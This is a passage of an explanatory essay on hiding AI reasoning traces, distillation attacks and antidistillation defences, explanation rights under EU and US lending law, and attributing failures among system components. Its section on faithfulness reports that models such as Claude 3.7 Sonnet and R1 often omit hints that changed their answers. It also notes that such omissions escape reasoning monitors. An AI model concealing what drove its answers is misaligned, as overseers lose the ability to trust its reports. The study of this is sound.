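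These policies apply to developers, and people who use a developer's app see at most what the developer receives. Anthropic has a separate model write the summaries, and some of its models may refuse requests to repeat their reasoning in the answer. OpenAI lets developers carry encrypted reasoning from one request to the next, but removes that reasoning if they switch to a different family of models. It describes this removal as one of its "safeguards against distillation".

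Companies that release a model's weights can't hide its reasoning, because anyone can run the model and read everything it writes. DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known example. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, called gpt-oss, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on their raw reasoning. OpenAI advises developers against showing this text to end users, but says that it may help interpretability research. Its hosted models do not offer raw reasoning "for the time being", so the text is withheld from both researchers and the public.

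### Developers' complaints

Developers objected as soon as OpenAI hid the reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison called it a step backwards that he could run a complex prompt but not see how the model had processed it. He interpreted OpenAI's phrase "competitive advantage" as a wish to stop other companies from training on the reasoning. He also noted that customers still paid for the hidden text.

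Some developers did not realise that the model's reasoning was hidden from them. The programming tool Claude Code saves a log of each session, and in June 2026 a developer looked there for the model's reasoning. 0o_MrPatrick_o0 reported in *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary* that the log contained a 600-character encrypted signature and no text.

Summaries can also go missing. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers complained that they often received no summary after requesting one. A reply described this as "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when the developer had given the model tools, such as a search engine. This is unfortunate because a model that uses tools can go wrong in more ways than one that only answers questions. *Missing Gemini thought summaries* reports a similar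 problem with one of Google's models, although Google advises developers to read the summaries when a model gives an unexpected response. These are individual complaints, so they don't establish how often summaries go missing.

### How much a student learns from reasoning

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured what hiding a model's reasoning protects. They trained two small student models on R1's outputs for 10,000 questions. They chose R1 as the teacher because its full reasoning is public. The table shows the students' accuracy on MATH500 (competition problems) and JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics).

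| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| Answers only | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| Reconstructed reasoning and answers | 71.8% | 50.2% | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| Full reasoning and answers | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

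Full reasoning raised Qwen's score on JEEBench by 15 percentage points, while answers alone lowered it by 7. Summaries did only slightly better than answers alone. Qwen gained little on MATH500 from any of the data, probably because its developers had already optimised it for that test. But full reasoning lowered Llama's accuracy on a programming benchmark from 13.1% to 9.8%.

The fourth row weakens the case for hiding the reasoning text. Zhang and colleagues trained another model to take a question, a summary and an answer, and write plausible reasoning that connects them. This reasoning need not match the teacher's to be useful for training the student. For Llama on JEEBench, it worked about as well as the teacher's real reasoning.

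They then did the same with a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, whose answers to 10,000 questions cost them $173.28. Qwen scored only 1.6% on JEEBench when trained on the model's summaries and answers without reconstruction, and 43.7% with reconstruction. But the model that did the reconstructing had learned from R1, and training Qwen directly on R1's public reasoning also gave 43.7%, so a rival would have gained nothing on this test by copying OpenAI. The attack made more difference when the reconstructing model had learned only from a much weaker open model: Qwen scored 31.6%, compared with 19.7% when trained directly on the weak model's reasoning. Copying a closed model therefore seems to help mainly when it is much better than the open models available.

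Training on partial reasoning can be worse for a student model than training on none. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained students to complete tasks on websites, using a teacher whose blocks of reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters. Students succeeded on 41.5% of tasks when they trained on the full text and 33.6% when they saw only the actions. When the researchers cut each block off at 500 characters, success fell to 31.0%, and at 250 characters it fell to 26.8%, perhaps because the students learned to stop reasoning partway through. Cutting text off is still not a good defence, because a rival could delete the fragments and train on the actions alone, which gave 33.6%.

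### Accusations of copying

In early 2025, DeepSeek faced allegations that it had improved R1 by training on outputs from American companies' models. According to Javaheri and colleagues, DeepSeek's researchers rebutted them later that year in a *Nature* article, but the allegations resurfaced in 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic accused several competitors of large-scale distillation campaigns against its reasoning models. In a September 2026 advisory, three American agencies, including the FBI, accused AI companies based in China of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns".

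All of these remain allegations by the companies affected or by their government. Javaheri and colleagues note that little information is public and that nobody outside the accused companies knows how they trained their models. According to Anthropic, attackers used many accounts in different locations, and some used Claude to grade a rival model's answers during training. Hiding Claude's reasoning would not prevent this grading, because the grade is given in the answer itself.

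### Making published reasoning harder to copy

A company could instead publish reasoning that people can read but students learn little from. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a well-known method for this. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word, according to a list of probabilities. The method changes the choice by giving each possible token a new score:

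score(token) = log p(token) + λ × h(token)

Here p is the teacher's own probability for the token, and h estimates how much a student's error on some task would rise if the student trained on that token. The teacher's owner does not have the rival's student, so it calculates h with a stand-in model. The number λ sets the strength of the effect.

Suppose the teacher would write "subtract" with probability 60% and "remove" with probability 40%. If λ × h is 0 for "subtract" and 1 for "remove", the probabilities become about 36% and 64%. Either word makes sense to a reader, but the teacher is now more likely to write "remove", which is worse for students.

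Readers often notice the damage. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical text, nonsensical tokens and endless repetition, and that another defence, DOGe, makes the reasoning change topic abruptly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found cases where the reasoning for an English question switched to another language. The final answer can still be correct, so a company that checks only its model's accuracy would miss the problem.

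*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) presents PART, a method that rewrites the teacher's reasoning after the teacher has finished, so the answers stay the same. It reduced how much student models with up to 32 billion weights could learn. But people then read reasoning that was reworded to hinder distillation rather than to explain the answer.

Javaheri and colleagues argue that researchers have tested these defences against an unrealistically weak attacker. Earlier tests measured the student model immediately after distillation, but a serious rival would then train it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and successful attempts become more likely. A model cannot learn this way from a problem it never solves. Distillation increases the range of problems that the student can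 solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more reliably. The copied reasoning therefore only has to be good enough for the student to solve these problems occasionally.

Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three weakened the student at first. After reinforcement learning, students from the two milder settings performed almost as well as one trained on normal reasoning. The strongest setting had a lasting effect, but it made the teacher too bad for anyone to want to use. They think even a 10% loss would be too much for a company to accept.

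Summaries did no better. The researchers collected summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and had a weak open model expand them into longer reasoning. They could compare the expanded versions with the full hidden reasoning for the Claude and GPT models. After reinforcement learning, the student model did about as well with the expanded summaries as with the real reasoning.

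These experiments used only mathematical problems and student models with at most 3 billion weights, so the result may not hold for a rival training a very large model to write software. The argument is still strong, because a summary that lets a person follow the solution probably also lets another model fill in the steps. The same argument applies to PART, which is designed to preserve the information in the reasoning, though Javaheri and colleagues did not test it.

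They recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many queries instead of weakening every response. This is difficult when attackers spread their queries over many accounts, and companies seem to have detected such campaigns only after they happened. Blocking one dangerous subject is easier. According to Anthropic, safeguards that prevent Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions stopped one attempt to copy its abilities in that area.

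Summaries still offer some protection. They make an attacker do extra work, and they can remove passwords or other private information that a model includes in its reasoning.

### Whether the reasoning is faithful

People debating secrecy assume that the hidden reasoning would explain the model's answer, but it may do so only in part. The reasoning can affect the answer because the model generates each token from the text before it, whereas a SHAP value plays no part in the prediction it describes. But the model also does a great deal of computation between one token and the next, and the written reasoning need not include everything that influenced the answer.

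To test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) cites this research and earlier findings that models can justify biased or wrong answers without revealing what caused them.

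Both models are old, and the figures may not apply to current ones. More recently, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered the hidden reasoning behind 18 of Claude Opus 4.8's answers to problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. In 9 of the 18, the model stated the answer before deriving it. The model may have guessed the answer and then checked it, as people do, so this doesn't prove that the derivation was for show. It may also have remembered some answers, because the competition took place more than a year earlier. In that case, the derivation would be a correct solution but not the reason the model gave that answer.

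OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* is more encouraging. OpenAI finds this limitation reassuring because it relies partly on monitoring its AI agents' reasoning, and a model that can't easily control what it writes there will find it hard to hide a plan. However, a model that follows a hint, such as a professor's remark, without ever writing about it has nothing to conceal, so it doesn't need this control to leave the hint out.

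The written reasoning is therefore better evidence of what a model used than of what it ignored. If the document reader writes that it is using net pay and returns the net figure, it very probably did use net pay. But the applicant's name may have affected the result even if the reasoning does not mention it.

### What a summary leaves out

Summarizing the reasoning can lose more information, because a second model selects what to keep. Anthropic tells developers that its summaries preserve the key ideas. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that the hidden reasoning of several Claude models was about five times as long as the summary. In one case it describes, the summary of a solution to a mathematical problem covered only how to format the answer. This one example does not show that summaries are usually bad, and customers cannot find out how common such cases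 are.

Hiding the full reasoning probably harms the loan applicant least. She can spot the wrong income from the lender's figures alone, and few applicants would read several pages of a model's notes about a payslip. It does more harm to someone who relies directly on a model's answer, because a full trace might show that the model switched between two answers and then guessed, while a summary might present only the argument for the one it chose.

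A summary such as "read the payslip and extracted the income" hides the sentence about net pay that would be useful to the lender's engineer. She could still find the cause by editing the payslip and running the model again, as CHIVE does with prompts. This takes little computation for a single document, but it could take a great deal for an agent that has worked for hours and taken hundreds of actions. Reading the agent's reasoning would show her where to look. An engineer who can read the reasoning as it appears can also stop the agent before it goes far in the wrong direction.

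An auditor who wants to know whether the document reader treats foreign names differently should mainly test pairs of payslips that differ only in the name. The reasoning can still help the auditor decide what to test, since even one remark about a name among thousands of traces would be a lead. A summary could easily omit that remark. The lender has only the summaries and the encrypted text, so the auditor would have to ask the company that owns the model for the full traces.

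That company could show more of the reasoning to auditors and engineers than to the public. A few refusal letters can reveal a small lending model, but distillation usually takes thousands of examples. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of questions put to GPT-5.4 mini from 5,000 to 15,000, Qwen's score on MATH500 was still rising, from 67.0% to 80.8%. An engineer investigating one failure may need only a few dozen traces. A company could therefore let each verified customer read a limited number in full, under a contract that forbids training on them. Rivals could collect more by opening many accounts, but they would have to pass verification each time, and the summaries they can already get seem to teach a student model nearly as much.

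## What the law requires companies to disclose

In most of the cases so far, a model's owner decided how much each reader could see. The law limits that choice for lenders. In Europe, people have a right to information on how an automated decision about them was made. In the United States, lenders must state their reasons for refusing credit. Both legal systems have had to deal with companies that regard their models as trade secrets.

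### The case of the phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people extra rights when a company makes an important decision about them entirely by computer. If a lender refuses an online application this way, the applicant can usually ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this phrase entitled anyone to an explanation of a particular decision. The leading ruling on this question is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

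An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract that cost €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell CK more than it already had. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the information the agency had provided did not let CK understand her score. The agency still told her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough.

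CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought the agency should give CK the personal data it had used, its formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information the agency had sent CK showed that she had very good credit. It asked the Court of Justice how much the GDPR required the agency to disclose.

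### Why a formula is not enough

The Court began with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between the law's language versions. Some versions stress usefulness or relevance, others stress importance, and the English and German words can also mean "intelligible". The Court decided that these meanings complement each other.

The Court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so it held that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The company has this duty even if its model is complicated.

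Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. CK could have received the formula the expert wanted her to have and understood no more than before. The lending model is different, because most applicants could work out its formula on a calculator. Publishing it with a few sentences of explanation would probably comply, but the lender does not have to, because the Court endorsed earlier guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities under which a company need not disclose its full algorithm.

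The Court said that the Vienna court could, for example, accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result of an assessment like CK's. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term. It did not require such explanations or limit them to changes that a person can make. CK's data included her date of birth, so the agency might comply by telling her that an older customer would have got the contract. She could use that to contest the decision, but it would not give her recourse, because she cannot change her age.

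A different part of Article 15 covers errors in the data by letting people see the personal data a company holds about them. The applicant whose payslip was misread could use it to learn that the lender had recorded her income as 30, and then have the figure corrected. The Court added that CK could request the credit profile the operator had relied on. If the profile differed from the result the agency had sent her, the agency had to explain the difference.

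### A letter that would comply in Europe

Suppose that the applicant in the running example lives in the EU, the amounts are in euros, and the lender's computer refused her without human involvement. If she asked for an explanation, a letter like this would probably be enough:

> Our computer system refused your application because your score was too low. It calculated the score from three facts: your income (€30,000), your debts (€12,000) and your savings (€5,000). Income and savings raise the score, and debts lower it. Your score was too low mainly because your income is below our average applicant's. With debts of €8,000 and no other changes, we would have approved you. There are other ways to qualify. If any of these figures is wrong, you can tell us and we will correct it. You can also give us your point of view, contest the decision, or ask a member of staff to review it.

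The letter is actionable because it gives her a target that works and a way to correct or contest the decision. It also reveals only about one point on the decision boundary. However, a national court might want the lender to show how changing each of the three facts would have affected the result, and three targets would reveal most of the formula.

Some methods for protecting models add true but irrelevant facts to the reasons given for a decision. A lender that did this would not comply with the law, because the applicant would no longer know which of her data the lender had used.

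### When the company claims a trade secret

According to the GDPR's introductory text, access to personal data should not harm trade secrets, but a company should not use trade secrets as a reason to refuse all information. The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that a company that thinks the information it owes someone contains trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person receives.

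Austrian law normally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, so access has to be decided case by case.

Companies have a reasonable case for secrecy. Rivals might copy the formula, and the expert's list of scores would have exposed information about many other people. The procedure partly addresses both concerns, because the authority's staff owe a duty of professional secrecy. The authority's role is similar to that of the mediators Cofone and Strandburg propose. But the company no longer controls the outcome, because a court can order full disclosure to the person if it finds that she needs all the information to defend her rights.

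The procedure also partly addresses the Vienna court's concern about false explanations. CK could not have checked a simple explanation without seeing the formula, but an authority that has the formula can do so by running it on her data.

Claimants' strongest complaint is how long the process takes. CK won in Austria in October 2019, and the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, after which the Vienna court still had to decide what the agency had to disclose to her. Few people would litigate for that long over a phone contract. The ruling should shorten later disputes, since a company can no longer simply answer that its model is secret. But the Court left national courts to decide whether a particular explanation is good enough, so courts in two countries could require different explanations for the same refusal.

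### When an employee takes part in the decision

Article 15(1)(h) mainly covers decisions that a computer makes alone. The Court's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made it harder for lenders to avoid the article by having an employee sign each refusal. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it accepts or rejects a customer.

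Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further (current text on the European Commission's website, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It covers company decisions based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. A person can request an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

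In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) confirm that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. Many lawyers thought the GDPR's rules did not apply if an employee looked at each case, even one who tended to trust the computer too much. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 86 covers any use of a system that is likely to influence the result substantially. A system that its developer has properly classified as not high-risk is exempt, but in their view a lender can't escape the duty by claiming it used a high-risk system only in a minor way.

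If a caseworker had made the final decision, the lender's letter to the applicant could therefore add: "A scoring system recommended that we refuse your application. A caseworker could have overruled the recommendation but followed it." This would help her decide whether to ask for a fresh review. Article 86 does not require the lender to tell her what to change.

The two rights rarely overlap, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, concludes that Article 86 does not apply if a person can get an explanation under the GDPR.

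### Whether Article 86 has started to apply

The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council had amended it shortly before through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out which dates moved. For lending and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the main duties of the companies that develop and use those systems now apply from December 2, 2027.

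The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply yet.

Another amended provision, Article 111(2), supports the later date. If a high-risk system was in use before the date the classification rules apply, the Act covers the companies that operate it only if they significantly change its design after that date. This includes every lending system in use in December 2026. Read literally, the provision means that nobody can use Article 86 against such a system before December 2027, or afterwards unless its design changes significantly. Retraining the lending model alone might not count as a change of design.

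The literal reading of the exception seems stronger than one based on its purpose, because the provision refers to the whole Act except the ban on certain practices. An applicant could fairly argue that the exception is meant to spare companies new technical requirements and certification, and that explaining a refusal needs neither. Until a court decides, a lender that wants to be safe can answer requests under Article 86, which should take little extra work if it already writes letters like the one above.

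A lender might also argue that a formula with four numbers is too simple to count as an AI system under the Act. That argument would not affect the applicant's rights under the GDPR, which has no such threshold. Those rights may change too, since the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a wider package. According to the security company usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, agreement on the rest of that package is expected in the first half of 2027.

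### What consumer groups want

BEUC wants official guidelines that would make explanations under Article 86 "meaningful, actionable, and linked to enforcement". Companies would explain important decisions without being asked. If they thought they owed no explanation, they would have to say why within a short deadline. A person who suspected a breach after reading the explanation could complain to the authority that enforces the Act.

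BEUC uses "actionable" mainly to mean that the explanation should help people complain. Complaining is a real step, but a different one from learning how to get the loan. Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that the right to complain under the Act is strong enough to count as a legal remedy. BEUC also hopes that explanations will reveal biased data or poor testing, which seems too much to expect from a letter about one refusal. Auditors are much better placed to find such faults.

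The proposal to send explanations automatically is more convincing, because many people will not know they can ask for an explanation. A lender that already generates explanations can also add them to its refusal letters cheaply.

### American refusal notices

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending, has entitled refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must either give the main reasons or tell her that she can request them. Stating only that she did not meet the lender's internal standards or reach the required score is not enough.

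The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender that uses a scoring system can find the reasons. They must be factors that the system actually scored, and a list of more than four is unlikely to be helpful. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose that people who only just qualify for the loan have an average income of 32, debt of 9 and savings of 5, which gives a score of 0.3.

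| Feature | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Points below that average | Average of those who just qualified | Points below that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | 5.0 | 32 | 1.0 |
| Debt | 12 | 10 | 1.6 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Savings | 5 | 10 | 1.5 | 5 | 0 |

For a linear model, the first method gives the same numbers as SHAP with the signs reversed. It makes income the main reason here, while the second method makes debt the main reason and leaves out savings. The commentary accepts either method, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully give the same applicant different reasons. The second method is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to reapply, because it compares her with people who only just got the loan.

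Using the first method, the lender could comply with a very short explanation:

> We could not approve your application. The main reasons were your income, debts and savings.

The notice would also have to include a standard statement about discrimination and the name of the lender's regulator. But the lender would not have to give any amounts. Under the commentary, it need not even describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence". Applicants can usually guess whether a value was too low or too high, but the person described earlier who could get a loan only by lowering her income would guess wrong.

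The notice does show her which facts to check. If she knows her income is 38 and the notice lists income as a reason, she might ask what figure the lender used.

### Guidance on complex models

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, has applied these rules to complex models twice. The first document, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if a black-box model makes those reasons hard to identify. According to NASCUS, an association of American credit union supervisors, the circular described refusal notices as a way for people to improve their credit or correct lenders' mistakes. This purpose is close to that of an actionable explanation, although the rules require only the reasons.

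The sample forms that come with Regulation B include a checklist of common reasons for refusing applicants. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that in September 2023 the CFPB said lenders may not rely on the checklist if its reasons do not accurately and specifically describe why they refused the applicant.

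Two of the reasons on the checklist are "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". Either would sound right to the applicant refused by the lending model, but the model does not use the amount she asked for or compare her debt with her income. If she believed the first reason, she might reapply for a smaller loan and get exactly the same score.

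Lenders must also name factors that seem strange to applicants. CDIA, the trade association of American credit reporting companies, notes in its summary of the 2023 circular that people may not expect a lender to use data from outside their application or credit file. The official commentary requires the lender to disclose the actual reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

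The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It withdrew many other guidance documents at the same time, which the law firm Krieg DeVault links to a policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, responded with a paper on the "continued vitality" of 67 withdrawn documents. A lender that wants to cite the 2023 circular should check its current status. The duty to give specific reasons does not depend on either circular, because the Act and Regulation B still impose it, and the commentary still requires the reasons to be the actual ones.

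The withdrawal may make federal agencies less likely to take action against lenders that send vague notices. Applicants can still sue under the Act, but they would have to suspect that the stated reasons were wrong, which is difficult without seeing the model.

Lenders can object, with some justification, that these rules discourage them from using more accurate models whose reasons are hard to extract, especially models with many interacting inputs. But a lender that cannot identify its actual reasons also can't easily tell whether they are lawful, and Rudin's work suggests that readable models often do about as well on this kind of data.

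### A secret score in a criminal court

The best-known American ruling on a secret model is a criminal case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered the sentence of Eric Loomis. Prosecutors had linked Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The sentencing judge received a report from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated Loomis as high risk. The judge mentioned the rating when he denied Loomis probation and sent him to prison.

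Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The company that sold COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not find out how the tool had weighed the facts about him or challenge its accuracy. The court rejected his argument. COMPAS had used public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, and he could check both for mistakes. The court also accepted the sentencing judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

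The court barred judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to give other reasons for the sentence. It also required reports that include COMPAS scores to warn judges that the company has kept the method secret, and that some studies raise questions about whether the tool classifies too many minority offenders as high risk. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result, but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

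Under the same reasoning, the applicant in the lending example would be entitled to see her income, debt, savings and score, but not how the model combined them. She could find the misread payslip, but not an error in the model itself, such as a weight that a programmer had typed as −8 instead of −0.8, because her three figures would all look correct. The Wisconsin court relied on the judge's discretion to deal with such faults, but a judge who is warned only that the method is secret has no way to find them. A person refused a phone contract in Vienna has a stronger right to an explanation than Loomis had when a judge sentenced him to prison. The Loomis ruling does not govern private lenders, since due process limits only the state.

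### Trade secret exceptions in state law

Some American states let businesses withhold trade secrets under their newer rules on automated decisions. California's privacy regulations will apply from January 1, 2027 to businesses that use automated technology for important decisions, including decisions about lending, housing and jobs. People will be able to ask about the logic of the technology and how the business used its output to make a decision about them, but the business can leave out trade secrets. The EU's highest court rejected an Austrian rule that had much the same effect.

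The loan applicant would probably gain little from the California rules, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy act, which includes most of what a lender collects. The rules would be more useful to someone whom a computer had rejected for a job.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 included a more balanced exception for trade secrets. The original version required a company that used AI to refuse someone a loan to state its main reasons and how far the system had contributed to the decision. The company could withhold trade secrets, but it had to tell the applicant that it was withholding something and on what basis. Such a notice places almost no burden on the company and lets the applicant know that there is something to challenge. The state postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect, so the text is more useful as a model for drafting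 than as a guide to current law.

### Whether the law ever forces a company to release its model

None of these rules requires a private company to publish its model. In Europe, a company may have to give its formula to an authority or a court, which could pass it on to the person affected if her rights depend on it. An American applicant who sues a lender can ask the court to make it disclose the formula, usually under a confidentiality order, but Regulation B gives her no right to see it.

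Explanations that are each lawful can together make a small model public. An American notice that lists income, debt and savings reveals little to a rival beyond which inputs the model uses, but it gives the applicant no target. European letters with targets are far more useful to applicants, but a few of them together could reveal the formula. Under the Court of Justice's procedure, a lender could argue that one more target would give a rival enough information to work out the model. To judge that argument, an authority would have to consider the letters the lender had already sent to other people as well as the complaint in front of it.

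## Finding which component caused a failure

With the misread payslip, an engineer who examined only the lending model would find nothing to fix, because the mistake happened before the model received its inputs. Comparing the payslip with the recorded figure would reveal the mistake.

The cause is much harder to find when several components are each slightly wrong, or when one has adapted to another's mistakes. The engineer then has to work out which component needs attention before repairing any of the models.

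### A blender on a cake

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) studied a system with three components that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words for things that may be in the photograph, each with a confidence score. A language model turns the words into 500 likely captions without access to the photograph. A reranker then compares the captions with the photograph and picks the best match.

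The system captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender in it. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of 0.57. The language model had generated a sentence about a very unlikely scene, and the reranker had chosen it despite the low score. A better output from any one of the three components would probably have prevented this caption, so no single component caused it.

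Mistakes can also cancel out. Another photograph showed a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed "computer", and the system wrote a nearly correct caption saying that a teddy bear was sitting on top of a computer. When the researchers corrected the list of words, the new caption described "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear". The language model apparently gave a bear in glasses too low a probability, so it added a person.

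### Correcting one component by hand

Nushi and colleagues wanted to know which component was worth improving before anyone spent months improving it. They paid people on Amazon's crowdworking platform to correct one component's output, fed the correction into the rest of the system, and had workers rate the resulting captions.

For the detector, workers added and removed words. For the language model, they marked captions that were badly written or made no sense, and the researchers removed these. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. The test used 1,000 photographs, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most workers rated it 4 or 5 out of 5.

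| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. The corrections and ratings showed they were wrong, and the full set cost only $1,850. But a better reranker could not fix every failure, because for 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten.

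Some local corrections did not improve the system as a whole. When workers corrected only the detector's words for activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%, a difference of seven photographs that may be due to chance. The language model often could not use the right verb sensibly and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

The small gain for the language model probably understates its importance, because workers could only remove its bad captions, not write better ones. Nushi and colleagues concluded that improvements to the detector would also require a more capable language model. The gains for the other components likely overstate what engineers could achieve, since they can rarely build a component as good as a group of careful people. The method also requires outputs that people can read and correct, so it doesn't work for components that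 exchange long lists of numbers.

### Why blame is hard to assign

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses the same captioning system to argue that the underlying problem is a lack of specifications, which would state the correct output for each input.

They compare the system with tax software, in which one component computes taxable income, another computes deductions and a third writes the return. If the return is wrong, an engineer can check each component against the tax rules. If the deductions component received the wrong income but applied the rules correctly, it did not cause the error. Repairing a faulty component may expose another fault that it had been hiding, but the repair should never make the system less correct.

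Developers use machine learning for captions because nobody can write down the rules for a good caption. They expect some wrong outputs and judge a model by how often it does well. It is therefore unclear whether a detector has failed when it lists a non-existent blender with a score of 0.57.

Kästner and colleagues think this problem is not entirely new. Telephone engineers found that call forwarding and call waiting each worked alone but conflicted when someone called a busy line, because neither feature's specification covered the other.

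The lending system combines the two kinds. The payslip states the applicant's gross pay, so the document reader's figure is either right or wrong. The lending model's decision about one person has no such standard. If 35% of people with her score would repay, refusing someone who would have repaid does not prove that the model is faulty. The lender can attribute a single mistake to the document reader, but it has to judge the lending model over many applicants.

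### Dividing the blame between two components

Suppose a lender's document reader, A, and its scoring model, B, together produce wrong decisions for 20% of applicants. Repairing only A raises the error rate to 22%, repairing only B lowers it to 16%, and repairing both lowers it to 6%.

Repairing only the document reader (A) could do harm. For example, it might have often recorded net pay instead of gross pay, and the developers might have fitted the scoring model (B) to those low figures. Given the correct, higher incomes, the old scoring model would approve too many people. A scoring model fitted to correct incomes works best once the document reader supplies them.

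The Shapley value is a way of dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. SHAP uses it to divide a prediction among features, and an engineer can use it to divide an improvement among components. Let v(S) be the number of percentage points by which errors fall when the engineer repairs the components in the set S. The credit for component i is

credit(i) = average over all orders of repair of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

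where S is the set of components that the engineer has already repaired when i's turn comes. With two components, there are two orders.

| Order of repair | Fall in errors from repairing A | Fall in errors from repairing B |
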